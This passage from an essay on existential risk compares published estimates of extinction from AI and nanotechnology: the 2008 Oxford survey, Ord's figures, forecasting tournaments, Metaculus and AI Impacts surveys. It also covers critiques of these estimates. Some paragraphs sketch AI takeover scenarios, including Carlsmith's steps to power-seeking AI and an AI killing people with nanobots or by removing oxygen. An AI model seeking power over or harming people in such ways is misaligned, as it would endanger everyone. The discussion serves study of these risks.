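Bostrom's calculations about timing depend on *x*, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Nobody can measure *x* or check forecasts of human extinction against a long record of outcomes, as weather forecasters can with rain, so every figure is a judgement. The people who gave the best-known figures were also often answering different questions.

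### Bostrom's first figure and the 2008 survey

In 2002 Bostrom described two ways to estimate the total risk. The direct way is to list the possible disasters, give each a probability, and subtract the sum from one to find the chance of escaping them all. The indirect way starts from general facts about the world. For example, astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations, perhaps because most destroy themselves once they have advanced technology. Bostrom thought this was weak evidence, since civilisations might instead be rare because a much earlier step, such as the origin of life, is improbable.

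He weighed both kinds of argument and gave his "subjective opinion" that it would be misguided to put the total probability below 25 per cent and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He showed no calculation and set no end date. The end date matters because a risk of only 5 per cent a century would add up to more than 25 per cent within six centuries. His total also covered existential disasters that leave survivors, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone.

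Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked a more precise question. They circulated a form at a conference in Oxford that July and asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19 per cent, meaning that half of the answers were higher and half lower. These were the medians for particular causes:

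| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

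The participants judged AI and nanotechnology, the two technologies Bostrom later named to *The Atlantic*, equally likely to cause extinction and more likely to do so than any other risk. They thought AI less likely than nanotechnology to kill a million people, but their median estimate for AI killing a billion people was the same as for extinction. They apparently expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone. For natural pandemics, their estimate for extinction was a hundredth of their estimate for a billion deaths. They also thought a nanotechnology accident far less likely than deliberate use, as Bostrom had in his 2002 ranking.

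Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal, advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt" and did not report how many people answered. They excluded blank answers, but some participants may have meant these as zeros, in which case the medians are too high. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference about global catastrophes. The conference opened with the launch of the book that contains Phoenix and Treder's chapter on nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's on AI.

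### Later estimates

Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, reached a similar total in *The Precipice* (2020), putting the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He gave 10 per cent for AI whose goals conflict with human ones, 3.3 per cent for engineered pathogens and 0.1 per cent for nuclear war, but no separate figure for nanotechnology. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later listed his figures alongside other people's.

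The Institute produced much lower figures with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics in the near future. They discussed their forecasts in teams, could revise them, and could win prizes for good written arguments. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 people as extinction. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI specialists' was 3 per cent. For extinction from any cause, the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent.

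Members of the public have forecast the risks from both technologies on the website Metaculus. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay, 2021) collected their estimates of the chance of near-extinction by 2100, meaning a disaster that cuts the population by at least 95 per cent within 25 years. Between June 2022 and September 2023, the estimate for nanotechnology fell from 0.06 to 0.01 per cent, while the estimate for AI rose from 1.56 to 3.39 per cent.

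AI researchers have given higher figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10 per cent and the mean had risen to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* ("It is not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid", 2026).

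In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a less extreme event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that their answers depended on how fast AI improves. The panel's median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is only a capable assistant, and 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030.

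This table lists all these estimates. The Metaculus figures are averages weighted by each forecaster's past accuracy, and the figures in the first and third rows are one person's opinion. The others are medians.

| Date | Respondents | Event | Horizon | Nanotechnology | AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bostrom | Existential disaster | None given | None given | None given | 25% or more |
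| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 5% weapons, 0.5% accident | 5% | 19% |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | No separate figure | 10% | 17% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Not asked | 0.38% | 1% |
| 2022 | 29 AI specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Not asked | 3% | – |
| June 2022 | Metaculus forecasters | At least 95% population loss | 2100 | 0.06% | 1.56% | – |
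| Sept 2023 | Metaculus forecasters | At least 95% population loss | 2100 | 0.01% | 3.39% | – |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | Not asked | 5% | – |
| Dec 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given | Not asked | 10% | – |
| 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people killed | 2100 | Not asked | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | 15% if rapid |

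Equal percentages in this table can refer to very different outcomes. Ord's 10 per cent and the AI researchers' 10 per cent both include futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The 2026 panel's 10 per cent is the chance that at least 800 million people die, which might leave more than seven billion alive. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists thought a catastrophe of that size was four times as likely as extinction.

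Some prominent people have also put the risk at 10 per cent or more over a much shorter period. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called 10 per cent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. A risk of 10 per cent a decade would add up to about 65 per cent over a century, far more than Ord's figure.

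### Why nanotechnology dropped out of the lists

Estimates of the risk from AI have clearly risen only where somebody repeated the same question, as AI Impacts and Metaculus did. The participants in Oxford in 2008 gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than either group in the 2022 tournament did. But AI has plainly risen relative to other dangers. In 2008 the Oxford participants thought it as likely as nanotechnology weapons to cause extinction, and by September 2023 Metaculus forecasters thought it more than 300 times as likely as nanotechnology to bring about near-extinction.

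The same forecasters still think a nanotechnology disaster would be extremely deadly. A November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) put the chance that nanotechnology would be the cause of any global catastrophe at 2 per cent, against 28 per cent for AI. But if a nanotechnology catastrophe did occur, the chance that it would kill at least 95 per cent of people was 48 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a biological one. The 2008 medians were similar, with extinction by nanotechnology weapons half as likely as a billion deaths from them. People seem to have changed their minds much more about how likely the disaster is than about how bad it would be.

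Slow progress in the laboratory is a good explanation for a low figure. The dates by which Drexler and Yudkowsky had once expected molecular nanotechnology passed without an assembler, and each year without one leaves less time for a disaster before 2100. But slow progress is a poor explanation for a sixfold fall in the 15 months from June 2022 to September 2023, because nothing in the laboratories changed that much in that time. A change of five hundredths of a percentage point may also mean very little when few people are forecasting.

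ChatGPT came out between those two dates, and the rapid advance of AI explains why forecasters became more worried about AI, but not why they became less worried about nanotechnology. The two risks can rise together, and AI that speeds up research might bring assemblers sooner. A greater risk from one cause has to lower the numbers for the others only when the question is about shares of a total, as with the figures of 2 and 28 per cent.

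Forecasters may also now count some of the risk from nanotechnology as risk from AI. Hadshar reports that teams in the 2022 tournament named "nanobots" among the means by which an AI might kill people, and one team cited Drexler's gray goo. If an AI designed and released a weapon, nearly all of these surveys would count the result as an AI catastrophe. Some members of the 2026 panel thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. None of the surveys in the table breaks down AI risk by weapon, so it is unclear how much of the old 5 per cent for nanotechnology is now included in the figures for AI.

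Part of the change comes from which questions were asked and who answered them. The tournament's organisers did not ask about nanotechnology, nor did AI Impacts or the researchers in Hamburg who surveyed experts on military technology. They presumably thought the subject less urgent than others, but the omission does not show that a second group of experts judged the risk to be small. Metaculus forecasters were asked in June 2022, and their figure was already about 80 times lower than the 2008 one. The two groups differed too much for the gap to show how far informed opinion moved in between. The participants in Oxford had come to a conference on catastrophes, whereas Metaculus is open to anyone who likes forecasting.

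### How far to trust the figures

Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the one AI Impacts had used. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly ten times the AI researchers' 5 per cent. Slightly different wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction are also likely to be more worried than most.

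AI Impacts' surveys have a milder form of this problem. In its latest survey, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, of which it used 1,580. People who find the subject important may have been more likely to reply. The group draws its sample from authors at leading AI conferences and a journal, and it thinks this leaves out many researchers at the most advanced companies, who now publish less. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complains in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 sample also left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

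The wording of a question matters almost as much. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be automated. Although the questions sound nearly the same, the first group expected an even chance by 2042 and the second by 2098. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* that framing affects the answers, but says it has kept the questions almost identical from year to year, so that a change over time is still meaningful. The doubling from 5 to 10 per cent is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

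Researchers also disagree too widely for the average or median of their answers to be treated as a consensus. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", pointing out that a quarter of the researchers in the latest survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

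#### Specialists and superforecasters

The tournament's organisers hoped that discussion would bring the two sides closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months, even though participants had a reason to share their best arguments. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

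The superforecasters and specialists disagreed about the risk of extinction even when they assumed that advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply existed by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the specialists' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. (The starting figures differ from the main results because fewer people answered.)

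Many of the doubts were about how an AI could reach everyone. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted tribes may include ten thousand people, twice the threshold for extinction. The team argued that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Participants on the other side replied that it might kill them without trying to, for example by removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding.

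The tournament's organisers scored 38 of its short-term questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which offers a limited check on both groups. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests, and the specialists 24.6 per cent. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology. Across all the short-term questions, they were about equally accurate. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

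The results are a reason to discount the superforecasters' views on how soon AI will advance, but a much weaker reason to discount their views on what advanced AI would do. A forecaster who was wrong about when AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that AI will not kill everyone.

#### Biases and incentives

Bostrom warned in 2002 about what he called good-story bias. People form their sense of what is realistic partly from films and novels, so they may overestimate dangers that make a good plot, such as a war with robots, and underestimate those that don't, such as an extinction too sudden for anyone to fight back. He thought that correcting for this bias would shift probability from dramatic disasters to dull ones, and might raise the total probability of disaster.

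People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when it is divided into named parts, which Sandberg and Bostrom call unpacking bias. Their form listed nanotechnology weapons and nanotechnology accidents separately, which may have raised both figures. A later form left nanotechnology out, which may have made people forget it.

Forecasts of extinction are also hard to reward, because nobody could collect a prize for a correct one. One Metaculus user joked that the best strategy is always to give the lowest possible chance, since a forecaster who is wrong will not be around to lose points. Another replied that hardly anyone will care about their points in 2100. The tournament's organisers tried to solve this by rewarding accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts. The best fifth of the superforecasters by this measure put extinction from AI at 0.088 per cent, well below the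 other superforecasters. But the superforecasters beat the specialists by predicting one another, which may only show that they knew one another's opinions well.

A forecast may also be low because the forecaster expects people to act to prevent the catastrophe. One reader of Hanania's essay noted that some optimists may be assuming governments will restrict dangerous AI. If so, their optimism is not a reason for governments to do nothing.

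### Thorstad's criticism and the case for estimating anyway

In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that figures such as Ord's are often much higher than the published evidence can support. This is a fair complaint about a number given without its reasoning. An estimate is easier to criticise when its author shows the steps, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did for AI. He gave 65 per cent for the chance that people could build the relevant kind of system by 2070, 80 per cent for strong incentives to do so, 40 per cent for its being much harder to build a safe one, and 65 per cent for some of the systems seeking power in very damaging ways. Multiplied together, these give about 14 per cent, and further steps brought his estimate of existential catastrophe down to 5 per cent. Changing the third figure to 10 per cent would lower that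 estimate to a little over 1 per cent. The figures for the steps are still guesses, and Carlsmith later raised his own total to more than 10 per cent.

Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) is about people who believe both that the risk is high and that reducing it is enormously valuable. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is then

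*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

which is 4*v* if the risk is 20 per cent and 99*v* if it is 1 per cent. If people cut this century's risk by a tenth, they gain 0.1*v* in both cases. A higher risk gives them more danger to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one, the same cut is worth about 20*v*. Bostrom assumes a drop of this kind when he writes of a "period of vulnerability", with a defence or a friendly superintelligence bringing the risk down. So anyone who uses a high estimate of risk to argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else also needs a reason to expect later centuries to be much safer.

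Estimates are still necessary. A government that names no figure still has to decide what to spend and what to forbid, and if it does nothing, it is in effect treating the risk as negligible. Nor can it wait to learn from experience, because nobody would survive an extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that even a total risk of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention because so much is at stake. Multiplied by the number of people alive today, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI gives about 30 million expected deaths, and the specialists' 3 per cent gives about 240 million.

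The superforecasters and the specialists disagreed about the odds, but both gave AI the largest share when the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among the dangers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

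But a small chance of an enormous loss does not justify every precaution. At the Metaculus figure of 0.01 per cent for nanotechnology, the same calculation gives roughly 800,000 expected deaths. That would easily justify paying some people to follow the laboratory work, but it is a weak argument for watching everyone on Earth. To choose between such measures, a government would also need to know how much each would reduce the risk and what new dangers it would create. The surveys in the table did not cover either question.
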